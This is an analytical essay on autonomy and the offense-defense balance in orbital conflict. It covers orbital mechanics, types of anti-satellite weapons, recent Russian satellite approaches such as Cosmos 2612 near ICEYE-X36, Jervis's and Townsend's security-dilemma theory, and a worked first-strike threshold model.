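# Autonomy and the offense-defense balance in orbital conflict

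## Satellites, orbits and the weapons used against them

Orbital conflict is fighting, or interference short of fighting, in which states attack each other's satellites or the ground stations and radio links they depend on. States have prepared for it for about sixty years. The space-security researcher Jessica West recounts in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (2026) that in the late 1960s the Soviet Union began testing weapons that chased satellites around the Earth, and that the United States ran an orbital intercept experiment in 1986. But there is no public record of one country destroying another's satellite in a war.

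Since those early tests, armed forces have come to rely on satellites for nearly everything they do, which, as West points out, gives them a reason both to protect their own and to attack the enemy's. Satellites are also getting better at maneuvering near one another, in some cases without a human command for each step. Strategists disagree about whether satellites that autonomously move, choose targets and act in groups would make it more tempting to attack first. Much of that disagreement stems from how orbits work.

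### Where satellites fly and what they do there

Low Earth orbit (LEO) extends from a few hundred kilometers up, where the air is thin enough for satellites to stay in orbit, to about 2,000 km. A satellite there moves at 7 to 8 kilometers per second and circles the planet in an hour and a half to two hours. Being close to Earth lets cameras capture more detail and radio signals arrive with little delay. But each satellite is in view from any one place for only about ten minutes at a time, so unbroken service requires a constellation, a group of satellites that provides one service together. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, had more than 11,000 working satellites in mid-October 2026, according to a count cited in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026).

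Most imaging satellites fly in low orbits. Some carry telescopes, and others, such as those of the Finnish company ICEYE, carry radar, which works at night and through cloud. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, China had more than 510 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance as of July 2026, which improved its chances of finding American aircraft carriers.

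Medium Earth orbit lies above low Earth orbit and is used mainly by navigation satellites. The American GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 km and circle the Earth twice a day. A receiver works out its position by timing the signals of at least four of them, and guided bombs, ships and telephone networks all use these signals. Navigation fleets are small. Gilbert and colleagues list 24 satellites for Russia's GLONASS and 37 for China's BeiDou, though some of BeiDou's satellites fly higher.

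A satellite in geosynchronous orbit (GEO), at 35,786 km, takes as long to circle the Earth as the Earth takes to turn. If it orbits above the equator, it stays over one spot, so a dish on the ground can point at it without moving. Militaries put large communications satellites in GEO, along with missile-warning satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Three or four of these can watch most of the planet except the far north and south, which some countries cover from elongated orbits.

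### Why movement in orbit is slow and costly

A satellite needs no engine to stay in orbit. It falls constantly, but it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it drops. It does need an engine to change its orbit, and engineers measure each maneuver by its delta-v, the change in velocity it requires. The propellant on board provides a fixed total of delta-v, and once that is used the satellite can no longer maneuver. Refueling in orbit would raise this limit. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, an annual survey edited by Victoria Samson and Kathleen Brett, examines what was probably a Chinese refueling experiment in the second half of 2025.

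Turning is the expensive change. Every orbit lies in a flat plane through the center of the Earth, and a satellite has no air to bank against, so tilting the plane means swinging its whole velocity into a new direction. The old velocity and the new one form two equal sides of a triangle, and the cost is the third side. For a speed v and a tilt θ:

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

A satellite about 700 km up moves at 7.5 km/s, and tilting its orbit by 10 degrees requires a velocity change of 2 × 7.5 × sin 5°, or about 1.3 km/s. With a chemical engine whose exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, that maneuver burns about 35 percent of the satellite's starting mass. Many satellites in LEO carry only enough propellant to change velocity by a few hundred meters per second over their whole lives. In GEO, where satellites move at about 3.1 km/s, the same tilt requires a change of roughly 0.54 km/s.

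Two satellites at the same height whose orbital planes differ by 10 degrees cross paths twice per revolution. If they reach a crossing together, they meet at 1.3 km/s, which is faster than a rifle bullet and equal to the velocity change needed to match their planes. An attacker who only wants to ram the target can therefore skip the plane change but has to get the timing right. An attacker who wants to inspect the target, jam it from close by or sit next to it awaiting orders has to match its plane.

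An operator can save propellant by taking weeks or months to line up a satellite's orbital plane with a target's. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates orbital planes around the planet's axis at a rate that depends on altitude, so if the satellite is parked a little above or below the target's altitude, the two planes drift into line. This works only for the direction in which a plane faces. Changing its angle to the equator still takes propellant.

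Moving along the orbit, which engineers call phasing, takes much less fuel than changing the orbit's plane, but it is slow. Counterintuitively, a chaser behind its target brakes to catch up. This drops it into a lower orbit, where it gets around faster, and it climbs back when it has caught up. For a drop of h in an orbit of radius r, the period shortens by a fraction of 3h/2r. Multiplying that by the circumference, 2πr, gives a gain of 3πh per revolution, so dropping 10 km gains only about 94 km each time around. At an altitude of 500 km, the far side of the orbit is some 21,600 km away along the track, so reaching it takes 229 revolutions, or about two weeks. The drop and the climb back together require a velocity change of about 11 meters per second, less than a hundredth of that needed for the plane change. Dropping 100 km instead requires ten times the velocity change but shortens the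 trip to a day and a half.

Drifting around the orbit is slower in GEO, because one revolution takes a day. A satellite that drops the same 10 km gains 94 km a day there and needs almost four years to reach the far side. From 100 km below, the trip takes nearly five months.

An attack by one satellite on another tends to begin with a long, visible approach and end very quickly. Radars and telescopes can follow the approach for days or months. Once the attacker is a kilometer from its target in the same orbit, a push of 10 meters per second closes the gap in under two minutes.

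### The kinds of counterspace weapon

A counterspace weapon is anything that disrupts, damages or destroys a space system, including its ground stations and radio links. An anti-satellite weapon, or ASAT, is a counterspace weapon that attacks the satellite itself. Samson and Brett track 13 countries that are developing counterspace weapons, and the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). The properties that matter most to a government in a crisis are how far a weapon reaches, how much warning the victim gets, whether the effect ends when the attack does, and whether the victim can tell who did it.

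| Weapon | Reach | Warning | Reversible? | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent missile | LEO; perhaps higher | Minutes in LEO, hours in GEO | No | Easy |
| Co-orbital weapon | Any orbit it can match or cross | Days to months of approach, then minutes or less | Depends on what it carries | Fairly easy if trackers followed it |
| Laser | Mainly LEO, from the ground | None | Dazzling yes, damage no | Moderate |
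| Microwave weapon | Short range, unless very powerful | None | Sometimes | Hard |
| Jamming and spoofing | An area on the ground, or a satellite's receiving beam | None | Yes | Moderate |
| Cyberattack | Anything with a network or command link | None | Often, with work | Slow |
| Nuclear explosion | Much of LEO | Minutes, or none if already in orbit | No | Fairly easy |

A direct-ascent weapon is a missile that climbs from the Earth and hits a satellite without entering orbit. It needs no explosive because the collision is fast enough to destroy the satellite. Missile-warning satellites can detect the heat of its rocket and see where it came from. China destroyed one of its own old satellites this way in 2007 and Russia did the same in 2021, and both tests created debris. The U.S. Space Force regards the Chinese missile as an operational weapon against satellites in low Earth orbit. It also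 suspects that China has a basic ability to reach higher, because a Chinese launch in 2013 peaked at 30,000 km. That is an inference from one trajectory, and nobody has hit a satellite at such a height.

A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit first and then maneuvers close to its target. The Soviet version took two revolutions to arrive, which gave the victim a few hours to react, according to Mowthorpe's *The Russian space threat and a defense against it with guardian satellites*. The modern Russian approach is to put the weapon near the target long before any war. Some Russian satellites release smaller ones and are nicknamed "nesting dolls". One of the smaller craft, Cosmos 2523, separated at 27 meters per second, fast enough that Mowthorpe thinks it was probably a projectile. Cosmos 2558 had been shadowing an American government satellite since 2022 when it released an object on June 28,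 2025, according to Meduza's *Space wars don't work like Star Wars* (2025). In an interview for RFE/RL's *Matryoshka Satellites, Robotic Arms*, DeAnna Burt, then the Space Force's operations chief, said the service believes the object is a kill vehicle. The object has not struck anything. General Stephen Whiting of U.S. Space Command went further in April 2026 and said that Russia was now fielding operational weapons of this type, though he did not name the system, according to Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026).

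Many harmless spacecraft could also serve as co-orbital weapons. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 cleared debris from GEO by capturing a dead navigation satellite and towing it away. A spacecraft that can do this could presumably remove a working satellite too.

Ground-based lasers can dazzle a satellite's camera for as long as the beam is on it, and stronger ones can burn the sensor. The Space Force says Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with five missile divisions to hide the movements of their launchers. It also expects that China could have lasers able to damage a satellite's structure by the late 2020s. An operator whose camera is dazzled over a particular missile base can probably tell who did it. Microwave weapons, which upset or burn out electronics, are harder to attribute because the result looks much like an ordinary breakdown.

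Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. GPS signals leave their satellites at a few tens of watts and travel 20,000 km, so a modest transmitter near the receiver can overwhelm them without affecting the satellite. An uplink jammer interferes with the signal going up to the satellite. It can sit anywhere within the satellite's receiving beam, and it disrupts every user of that channel. Cyberattacks can also disrupt a satellite service without touching the spacecraft. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of the satellite company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia about ten weeks later, which is a long delay if a response depends on attribution.

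A nuclear explosion in LEO would disable nearby satellites with its first burst of radiation and wear out many others over the following weeks, whoever owned them. Russia is reportedly developing a satellite to carry such a weapon. Western intelligence services suspect that Russia is also developing a weapon to scatter pellets in the path of Starlink satellites. Pellets too small for radar to detect would make an attack harder to attribute, but an analyst in PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* thought people would work out who was responsible once satellites started failing.

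In wars so far, Samson and Brett find, armed forces have used only the non-destructive kinds.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to sense, decide and act without a human command for each step. It comes in degrees, and people arguing about "autonomous weapons" quickly misunderstand each other when they have different degrees in mind.

A ground-commanded satellite carries out maneuvers that controllers plan and send up one at a time. The controllers need a radio link, and one ground station can reach a satellite in low Earth orbit for only about ten minutes per pass, so they must build many stations, relay through other satellites, or wait. A pre-programmed satellite follows a stored sequence, such as a burn at a set time followed by a photograph, even if the target has since moved away.

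Software on a supervised spacecraft measures the distance to the target and plans and corrects the maneuvers. A person watches and can call off the operation, or must approve particular steps, especially firing. A fully independent spacecraft chooses its target or its response and acts, and nobody can stop it in time. A supervisor who has a working link but only four seconds to judge what is happening has no effective veto.

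A satellite can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. Starlink satellites choose and carry out their own maneuvers to avoid collisions, so they are autonomous in a narrow task with no opponent.

Outsiders have great difficulty telling how autonomously a satellite is operating. Tracking data shows where it went, but onboard software and controllers on the ground could have produced the same track. Timing is probably the best clue. If a chaser responded to its target's dodge within seconds while out of contact with the ground, it would be hard to believe that controllers had commanded the response. There is no public evidence of this kind for any of the three episodes below.

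### What observers have seen since 2025

In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the second-ranking officer of the U.S. Space Force, said that five Chinese objects had been maneuvering around one another under control, and called it "dogfighting". The Space Force later explained that he meant three Shiyan-24C experimental satellites and two Shijian-6 craft, which had flown together in LEO during 2024. The satellites were making small changes within nearly the same orbit, which takes little propellant. No spacecraft can make the tight turns of fighter aircraft that the word suggests. Such maneuvering is militarily useful, but inspecting and repairing satellites requires the same skill. Guetlein's account did not establish whether the satellites coordinated among themselves or followed separate commands from the ground, which is the distinction that matters for autonomy.

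The United States has acknowledged having weapons in orbit but has disclosed almost nothing about them. On September 14, 2026, Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that the country "now has on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that he declined to elaborate when asked minutes later. The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, confirmed that its personnel operate the weapons. According to West, officials have not said what the weapons are, how many there are, which orbits they are in, what they do to a target, or whether anyone has tested them. In Space Force doctrine, "space control" covers both attack and defense, so the term doesn't reveal whether the weapons can also attack.

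Samson guesses that the weapons are jammers, which would fit the US government's aversion to creating debris. She told Smith that no government official had previously acknowledged a purpose-built weapon in space. The announcement broke no treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but it has no general ban on conventional weapons.

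Far more is public about the Russian case, thanks mostly to private trackers. On April 16, 2026, one rocket launched Cosmos 2609 to 2614, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). By May, four of them had moved close to ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite registered in the United States. They burned a good deal of fuel to enter its orbital plane, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia moves four satellites to close gap with commercial radar satellite*. The remaining maneuvers needed less fuel and could wait. David (2026), in *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite*, relays the Dutch satellite watcher Marco Langbroek's finding that Cosmos 2612 began a series of maneuvers on September 30 to match the height, shape and period of X36's orbit.

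Cosmos 2612 closed in on the U.S. satellite in mid-October. Novelly (2026) reports in *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* that the tracking company LeoLabs followed it from nearly 250 miles (400 km) away to about a third of a mile. By the phasing rule above, an altitude difference of 700 meters would close that distance in four days. On October 17 a satellite of the imaging company Vantor photographed the pair about a kilometer apart. Langbroek puts the closest approach in the early hours of October 18, at between 26 and 470 meters, a range that measurement error keeps from being narrowed. Cosmos 2612 began to drift away the same day.

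The purpose of the maneuver is disputed. Thomas DiNanno, a U.S. under secretary of state, called it deliberate, dangerously close and consistent with the use of weapons in orbit, according to InternetUA's *РФ могла відпрацьовувати космічну атаку на супутник, який передає дані Україні* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Greg Gillinger, an analyst at the American firm Integrity ISR, told Reuters that it looked like a rehearsal for a physical attack, since neither spying nor jamming would require going so near. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a crew practicing inspection would also want to get close. Michael Traut, who commands Germany's space forces, listed inspection and surveillance alongside interference as possible purposes. LeoLabs said its data did not establish hostile intent.

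The motive is less certain than most headlines made it seem. ICEYE sells imagery to Ukraine, and the Space Force says Ukraine uses the satellite that the Russians approached in May, but Gilbert and colleagues consider it unclear whether X36 in particular supports Ukrainian operations. As for autonomy, the maneuvers stretched over days, so ground controllers had ample time to plan each one.

ICEYE says X36 is still working. By early November Cosmos 2612 had fallen back to about 400 km, according to Gillinger, and two of its sister satellites were drifting toward the path of another ICEYE spacecraft, X37.

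## What "offense-defense balance" and "first-strike stability" mean in orbit

The Western officials who watched Cosmos 2612 close in on an American radar satellite had to guess whether Russia was practicing an inspection or rehearsing an attack. Such uncertainty can do harm even when nobody wants a war. When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals cannot be sure its aims are only defensive, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950.

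The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is severe in some circumstances and barely present in others, and many people who write about war in space still start from his account. One factor is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other factor is whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons and its neighbors will recognize them as defensive. Combining the two factors gives four cases.

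| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, though states may still manage to be secure together |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the "doubly dangerous" case. Leaders believed that attack had the advantage and saw little difference between an army that could defend and one that could invade, so they raced to mobilize once war seemed likely. The technology actually favored the defender, and Jervis thought Europe would have been in the "doubly stable" case if leaders had understood this.

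He also separated two questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of offense, and the answer shapes arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow, and the answer shapes crises. The two answers often agree, but they don't have to, and the difference matters a good deal in orbit.

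Jervis's table leaves out what states want and what they know about each other. Charles Glaser added both in a 2010 book, and Brad Townsend, then a U.S. Army officer advising the Joint Staff on space policy, applied Glaser's version to satellites in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020). In Glaser's scheme, a state may seek only security, or it may be "greedy", meaning that it wants wealth, territory or prestige. Each state has beliefs about the other's motive and about how well the other understands its own. If country A thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious and country B keeps arming, A will conclude that B is greedy, when B may just be unconvinced that A is peaceful.

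If the rival is probably greedy and attack has the advantage, Glaser rates the security dilemma as very severe. If the rival probably wants only security and defense has the advantage, the dilemma nearly disappears. If the two motives are equally likely, it is severe under an offensive advantage and mild under a defensive one. Townsend thinks even odds are the best anyone can hope for in orbit. Every country's satellites pass through the same space, so a state finds it hard to show restraint toward one rival while it builds weapons to deter another.

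### A cost ratio, and whether anyone can measure it

Townsend defines the offense-defense balance in space as the cost of the attacking forces compared with the cost of defending against them without significant loss of capability. The balance favors the attacker if one dollar spent on attack can defeat several dollars' worth of defenses. Townsend compares costs because definitions written for land warfare refer to taking territory, and there is none in orbit.

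Some scholars deny that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance. Townsend cites a 1998 exchange in which James Davis and others attacked the whole approach, and he concedes much of the point, since in practice analysts can only sort the costs into rough grades such as "low" or "extremely high". Military secrecy makes measurement even harder in space. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a "significant" loss, and analysts could reasonably disagree about that before considering any costs.

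Townsend replies that governments make decisions about weapons and war based on what they believe the balance to be, so the belief matters even if the true balance can't be known. The generals of 1914 are the obvious example. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who observed that when leaders think attack has the advantage, militaries guard their secrets more closely, and inflated estimates of the threat then go unchallenged. This is a concern in orbit because space programs are already among the most secretive that governments run.

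The reply works as an account of how governments behave. But Townsend's main thesis is that the common belief in an attacker's advantage is mistaken, and showing that requires at least a rough measure of the actual balance. His thesis therefore depends on that measure, and the argument for an attacker's advantage is worth examining with that in mind.

### The argument that attackers have the advantage

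James Finch and Shawn Steene, who both worked on space policy at the Pentagon, wrote that "holding space targets at risk is far easier and cheaper than defending them". Townsend disagrees, and complains that people usually repeat this claim without much support, but he lays out the argument for it in four premises.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so anyone who tracks one today can work out where it will be tomorrow. This lets an attacker choose the time and place of an attack, including a moment when the owner is unable to see what is happening. But if the weapon is also in orbit, the target's owner can track it too, and an approach that takes days is difficult to hide.

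Satellites are also fragile, and they become outdated. Every kilogram of shielding or spare propellant takes the place of a kilogram of camera or antenna, while the attacker can devote its whole weapon to the attack. A large military satellite may take nearly a decade to design and then stay up for 10 to 15 years, with no realistic way to upgrade it, so the weapon sent against it will almost always be newer. This describes the big satellites in GEO well, but it is less true of the mass-produced satellites in a constellation, which operators replace every few years.

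Another argument that orbit favors the attacker is cost. Townsend writes that "the bullet is always cheaper than the target", and Goodman (2024), in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, gives figures. Goodman, a Space Force major, notes that each new GPS satellite costs about $497 million, so the minimum working fleet of 24 would cost about $11.9 billion. By comparison, he cites an experiment in which a $420 radio kit jammed a drone's GPS receiver at close range. Jamming at useful military distances would also need an amplifier, which typically costs some tens of thousands of dollars. He also cites the United States' use of a Standard Missile-3 in 2008 to destroy one of its own reconnaissance satellites. The satellite was worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the operation cost between $40 million and $60 million, which Goodman conservatively counts as a ratio of one to four in the attacker's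 favor.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they use the price of the target, not the cost of defending it. The $420 kit jams GPS only for nearby receivers, while the satellites keep serving the rest of the planet. A fair comparison would set the jammer's price against that of a better antenna or backup navigation for the drone. The jammer might well still be cheaper, but by far less than 28 million to one. The satellite destroyed in 2008 had already failed and was falling out of orbit, so it could not have dodged. If its owner had spread the same work over ten cheaper satellites, an attacker would have had to fire ten times to get the same result, for at least $400 million at the 2008 price.

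The last premise is that space has no terrain. A defender on land can dig in behind a river and can usually shift reserves faster than the invader can. In orbit there is nothing to hide behind, and reinforcements have to be launched from Earth just as the attacker's weapons do. A satellite with enough propellant to flee loses its usefulness by leaving its orbit, so an attacker may be able to make it useless just by threatening it. Goodman adds that satellites used to be protected because few countries could find them, and that better tracking is removing this protection. He also expects better maneuvering to help the attacker, because nearly every gain in mobility on land, from chariots to tanks, did so.

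Townsend's argument goes too far in setting geography aside, because geography constrains an orbital attacker more than it does a satellite that can stay where it is. Theorists of land warfare count distance as an advantage for the defender, and orbital planes work much like distance. A weapon that starts in a different plane from its target may need more propellant to match the target's plane than many satellites in LEO ever carry. Townsend's reason is that geography constrains every country equally. Even launching from near the equator rather than from Kazakhstan adds only 22 percent to what a Soyuz rocket can carry to GEO, but equality between countries doesn't remove the defender's advantage in orbit. Missiles, lasers and jammers on the ground avoid most of this constraint, so the premise holds for them.

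Goodman also takes the spread of anti-satellite weapons as evidence that satellites are easier to attack than to defend. If defense were easier, he reasons, states would put more effort into protection. This is weak evidence because states can misjudge the balance, as the governments of 1914 did when they armed in the mistaken belief that offense had the advantage. States have also put a great deal of effort into protection lately, by launching satellites in large numbers.

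### One satellite, a constellation, a country

Townsend accepts nearly all of this for a single satellite, which he considers nearly impossible to defend. He disagrees about the attacker's goal. Armed forces use space to send and gather information, so an attacker has to cut off that information to stop them.

A communications user who notices interference can switch to another frequency or satellite within moments, and the attacker must then search for the signal again. Military traffic also shares commercial satellites with other users' traffic, so a strike could hit a neutral country's service and bring that country into the war. Information gathering is harder to protect because it requires a camera or radar that passes over the right place. Even so, there were 684 working Earth-observation satellites in 2018, nearly double the number two years earlier, and the American company Planet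 alone was photographing the whole globe every day at a resolution of three to five meters. Townsend makes an exception for satellites with no civilian counterpart, above all those that warn of missile launches.

So his answer depends on the level. Against one satellite, the balance strongly favors offense. For a constellation it is roughly neutral, depending on how many satellites there are and how easily the owner can replace them. For a country's overall ability to use space, it slightly favors defense, as long as the country can buy services from a neutral commercial market. Overall, he judged in 2020 that the balance was close to neutral but slightly favored offense, and he expected it to shift toward defense over the following decade as more constellations were launched. About 2,200 satellites of all kinds were working then. Starlink alone now has about five times as many, so by his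 reasoning the shift has probably already happened for communications in LEO.

There are good reasons to doubt how much comfort this offers. Goodman argues that technical constraints prevent the Space Force from moving all its missions to swarms of small satellites, so some valuable targets will remain few in number. Townsend himself expects commercial operators to skimp on protection to save money. A large constellation may also have one owner and one set of control software, which leaves it open to a cyberattack like the one on Viasat.

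A bigger problem is that Townsend sets a very high bar for the attacker by asking whether one country could entirely deny another the use of space. Losing satellite imagery for only the first two days of a war over an island could still seriously harm a navy. Campaign studies give more definite answers than the theory can about how much an attacker could achieve in those early days.

Much of the disagreement between the two officers arises because Goodman is evaluating satellites, while Townsend is evaluating the services they provide. The rest is a factual question of how much a particular military still relies on a few satellites it can't replace.

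### Telling a weapon from a repair craft

Jervis considered both the offense-defense balance and whether anyone can tell offensive from defensive forces. The second question may be the harder one in orbit. Townsend proposes classifying anything built to harm or interfere with satellites as offensive, whatever its owner's reasons, and anything else as defensive. This rule rests on an interpretation the United States has promoted since the 1950s, that "peaceful" use of space means non-aggressive use. That interpretation let the United States fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union, and other countries came to tolerate it.

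The habit is becoming harder to maintain because satellites now help to aim weapons, and Townsend admits that in any other setting people would treat such a system as a legitimate military threat. An American fleet commander who jammed China's reconnaissance satellites to save his ships would consider this defense, but under Townsend's rule it would be an attack.

Some of the hardware is also ambiguous. An interceptor built to stop ballistic missiles can also hit a satellite in low orbit, as a Standard Missile-3 did in 2008. Goodman gives a more innocent example, the ability to launch replacement satellites at short notice. This should calm a crisis by making an attack less worthwhile, but a rival can't be sure that the rockets would carry replacements rather than weapons.

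China's Shijian-21 (SJ-21), a declared debris-removal craft that towed away a dead navigation satellite, is the clearest case of dual use. It had to find the satellite, approach it, take hold of it and tow it elsewhere. Removing a satellite that is still in use would take the same steps and require no changes to the spacecraft.

Inspecting a satellite more closely does little to settle whether it is a weapon. Townsend notes that a military satellite may have the right shape for its declared purpose and still house a weapon, and that outsiders cannot log on to a "communications" satellite to test whether it relays calls. In 2014, after a Russian rocket released three declared communications satellites, a fourth object that had passed for launch debris began to maneuver. That year the United States revealed a secret program for photographing satellites in GEO, partly to learn what rivals had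 put there. But the inspection satellites have to approach other countries' satellites, and McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas note in the RAND report *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that a maneuver made purely for surveillance can look like preparation for an attack. Guard satellites, which would protect others by blocking or intercepting approaching objects, would raise the same doubt.

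Townsend thinks repair, refueling and debris-removal craft won't be very destabilizing, for two reasons. First, there will never be many of them, because a government or company will launch only as many as the business justifies, and a suspiciously large fleet would reveal hostile intent. Second, they will make poor weapons. He compares them to airliners, which can carry soldiers when unopposed but are useless against fighters and bombers.

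The arithmetic of GEO partly supports him. Raising a satellite 300 km above GEO takes a velocity change of only about 11 meters per second. The satellite then drifts almost four degrees of longitude a day, so ground antennas soon lose it. But if the tug releases it undamaged, the satellite can return using a similar amount of its own propellant. The tug also needs about eight days to reach another satellite 10 degrees further along the ring if it drops 100 km to catch up, so one tug could not carry out a surprise attack on a fleet. Nor has the tug been proven against a working satellite, which could resist by firing its thrusters, because the one that Shijian-21 towed was dead.

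The comparison with airliners fails for a different reason. An airliner would do badly in combat because it would be shot at, but as far as anyone knows, nothing shoots at tugs. A tug used as a weapon only has to reach a satellite and damage it, and a robot arm that can grip an antenna can presumably bend it. Although tugs are few, four would be enough to disable a service that depends on three or four satellites, and they could drift into place over a year of plausible servicing missions. Townsend's claim therefore holds for constellations in low orbit, where a handful of slow craft could do little, and is weakest in GEO, where the most valuable satellites are.

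Townsend judged in 2020 that people could still tell offensive from defensive space systems fairly well, mainly because so few dual-use craft existed, but he predicted that this would become harder. Since then China has demonstrated its tug, and the United States has announced weapons in orbit without saying what they do. Townsend's 2020 assessment fits the case in Jervis's table with some risk of aggression but no security dilemma. He saw that governments weren't behaving that way. His explanation was that they believed attack had the advantage and nobody could tell the weapons apart, so they acted as if they were in the "doubly dangerous" case.

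### First-strike stability

First-strike stability concerns whether governments would fire their weapons in a crisis, which is a separate problem from whether they buy too many. Analysts at RAND developed the idea for nuclear weapons in the last years of the Cold War. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared what each superpower would suffer if it struck first with what it would suffer if it waited and risked the other's first strike. RAND's main report on the project, *First-Strike Stability*, defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as driven by the posture of the forces to strike first in a crisis. Perception matters because a leader with no wish to attack may still fear that the other side feels cornered, and may act on that fear.

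Kent and colleagues concluded that stability depended more on the types of weapons and where they were based than on how many there were. Cutting numbers alone would do little for stability and might reduce it. A few missiles in silos that the enemy has mapped are a more tempting target than many missiles hidden at sea.

First-strike stability differs from the offense-defense balance because it can exist even when offense has an overwhelming advantage. There is hardly any defense against nuclear missiles, but Jervis saw no incentive to strike first when both sides keep theirs on submarines, since the attacker can't find the submarines and will be destroyed in return.

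Adding defenses can also make a crisis more dangerous. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that if a superpower built a nationwide shield against ballistic missiles, this would generally erode first-strike stability. The likely reason is that a shield too thin to stop a full-scale first strike might well stop the few missiles the victim had left to fire back. The shield's owner would therefore do much better by going first, and the other side would know it.

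Forrest Morgan, also of RAND, applied the idea to satellites in *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space* (2010). In a review of the book, Eric Sayers wrote that the main difference from the nuclear case is that the prospect of catastrophic destruction is largely missing. A leader who considers jamming or even smashing a satellite isn't weighing the loss of whole cities, so fear is a weaker deterrent than it is against nuclear attack. Morgan proposed deterring attacks both by threatening punishment and by making attacks achieve less. He also distinguished between satellites by function, and between destructive and reversible weapons, because the threshold for attack varies with the combination. A government might jam a communications link early in a crisis but still hold back from ramming a missile-warning satellite.

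A first strike in space could deprive the enemy of information and destroy its counterspace weapons before it uses them. The chance to destroy those weapons creates pressure to strike early. Owners of orbital weapons know that these are as easy to track and as fragile as any other satellite, whereas a missile on a truck is hard to find. A 2023 RAND study, described in Breaking Defense's *Norms plus counterspace weapons* (2023), warned that anti-satellite weapons that are themselves vulnerable to attack would make deterrence less stable, and that putting such weapons in orbit could create "use or lose" incentives.

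### The strike threshold

McClintock and his colleagues found that military planners often speak of a "first mover advantage" in space without saying what they mean by it. Their report distinguishes between being first to invest in a capability, first to reveal it, first to maneuver and first to use it. In all four cases, the researchers insist that the advantage be measured against waiting, so a government can be better off going first than waiting and still end up behind its enemy.

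A little algebra makes this precise for the case of using weapons. Let P be how well a country expects to come out if nobody attacks anything in space. (P need not stand for peace. There may already be a war on the ground.) Let S1 be how well it comes out if it strikes first, and S2 how well if the enemy strikes first. If the country waits, and p is the probability that the enemy then attacks, its expected result is (1 − p)P + pS2. If it strikes first, it gets S1. Striking first looks better when S1 is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

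p > (P − S1) / (P − S2)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, the probability of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting. The numerator is what the country gives up by starting a fight that might never have happened. The denominator is what it loses if the enemy attacks while it waits.

With P = 100, S1 = 60 and S2 = 20, the threshold is 40/80, or 50 percent. Changing the values of S1 and S2 moves it a long way:

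| Situation | S1 | S2 | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| The country's satellites could ride out an attack | 60 | 55 | 89% |
| Both sides rely on weapons that a first strike would destroy | 80 | 10 | 22% |
| Both sides have powerful weapons that a first strike could not reach | 25 | 20 | 94% |

These numbers are invented and illustrate only the direction in which each change pushes. Nobody has measured such payoffs.

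In the second row, the country loses little by being hit, so it can wait until an attack is almost certain. If the enemy's satellites are just as tough, a first strike achieves less and S1 falls too. Once S1 drops below S2, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so even a certain attack would not justify going first. The third row is the "use or lose" problem. Going second would be disastrous and going first does the country almost no harm, so believing there is about a one in four chance of attack is enough to justify striking.

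The last row shows how offense can be strong without any pressure to go first. Each side can wreck the other's satellites and neither can prevent it, so by Townsend's measure the attacker has an enormous advantage. But whoever strikes first gets struck back and ends up almost as badly off as the victim, so satellites would add little tension to a crisis between these two countries. The pressure to strike first depends on the gap between S1 and S2, which is the reward for being first, compared with the cost of a needless fight.

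Events outside space also affect these values. Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi, in a 2025 study of China for the American research organization CNA, note that even a temporary advantage in space could open decisive opportunities elsewhere, for example by blinding a fleet during a landing. This possibility raises S1. China's growing dependence on satellites has the opposite effect, because China has more to lose if the fighting in orbit spreads. They expect larger constellations in LEO to reduce the reward for moving first. Of the ten factors they examined, only China's dependence on satellites and the overall military balance seemed likely to help the United States deter an attack.

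Each country's estimate of p also depends on the other's. Suppose two countries each have a threshold of 50 percent and put the chance of an attack at 30 percent, so both wait. Then an important satellite goes silent for no clear reason, and one government raises its estimate to 55 percent and strikes, although the other had no plan to attack. The second government may anticipate this and strike first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called this dynamic the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. With a threshold of 22 percent, both would have struck before the satellite went silent, and with a threshold of 89 percent, neither would have struck even afterward.

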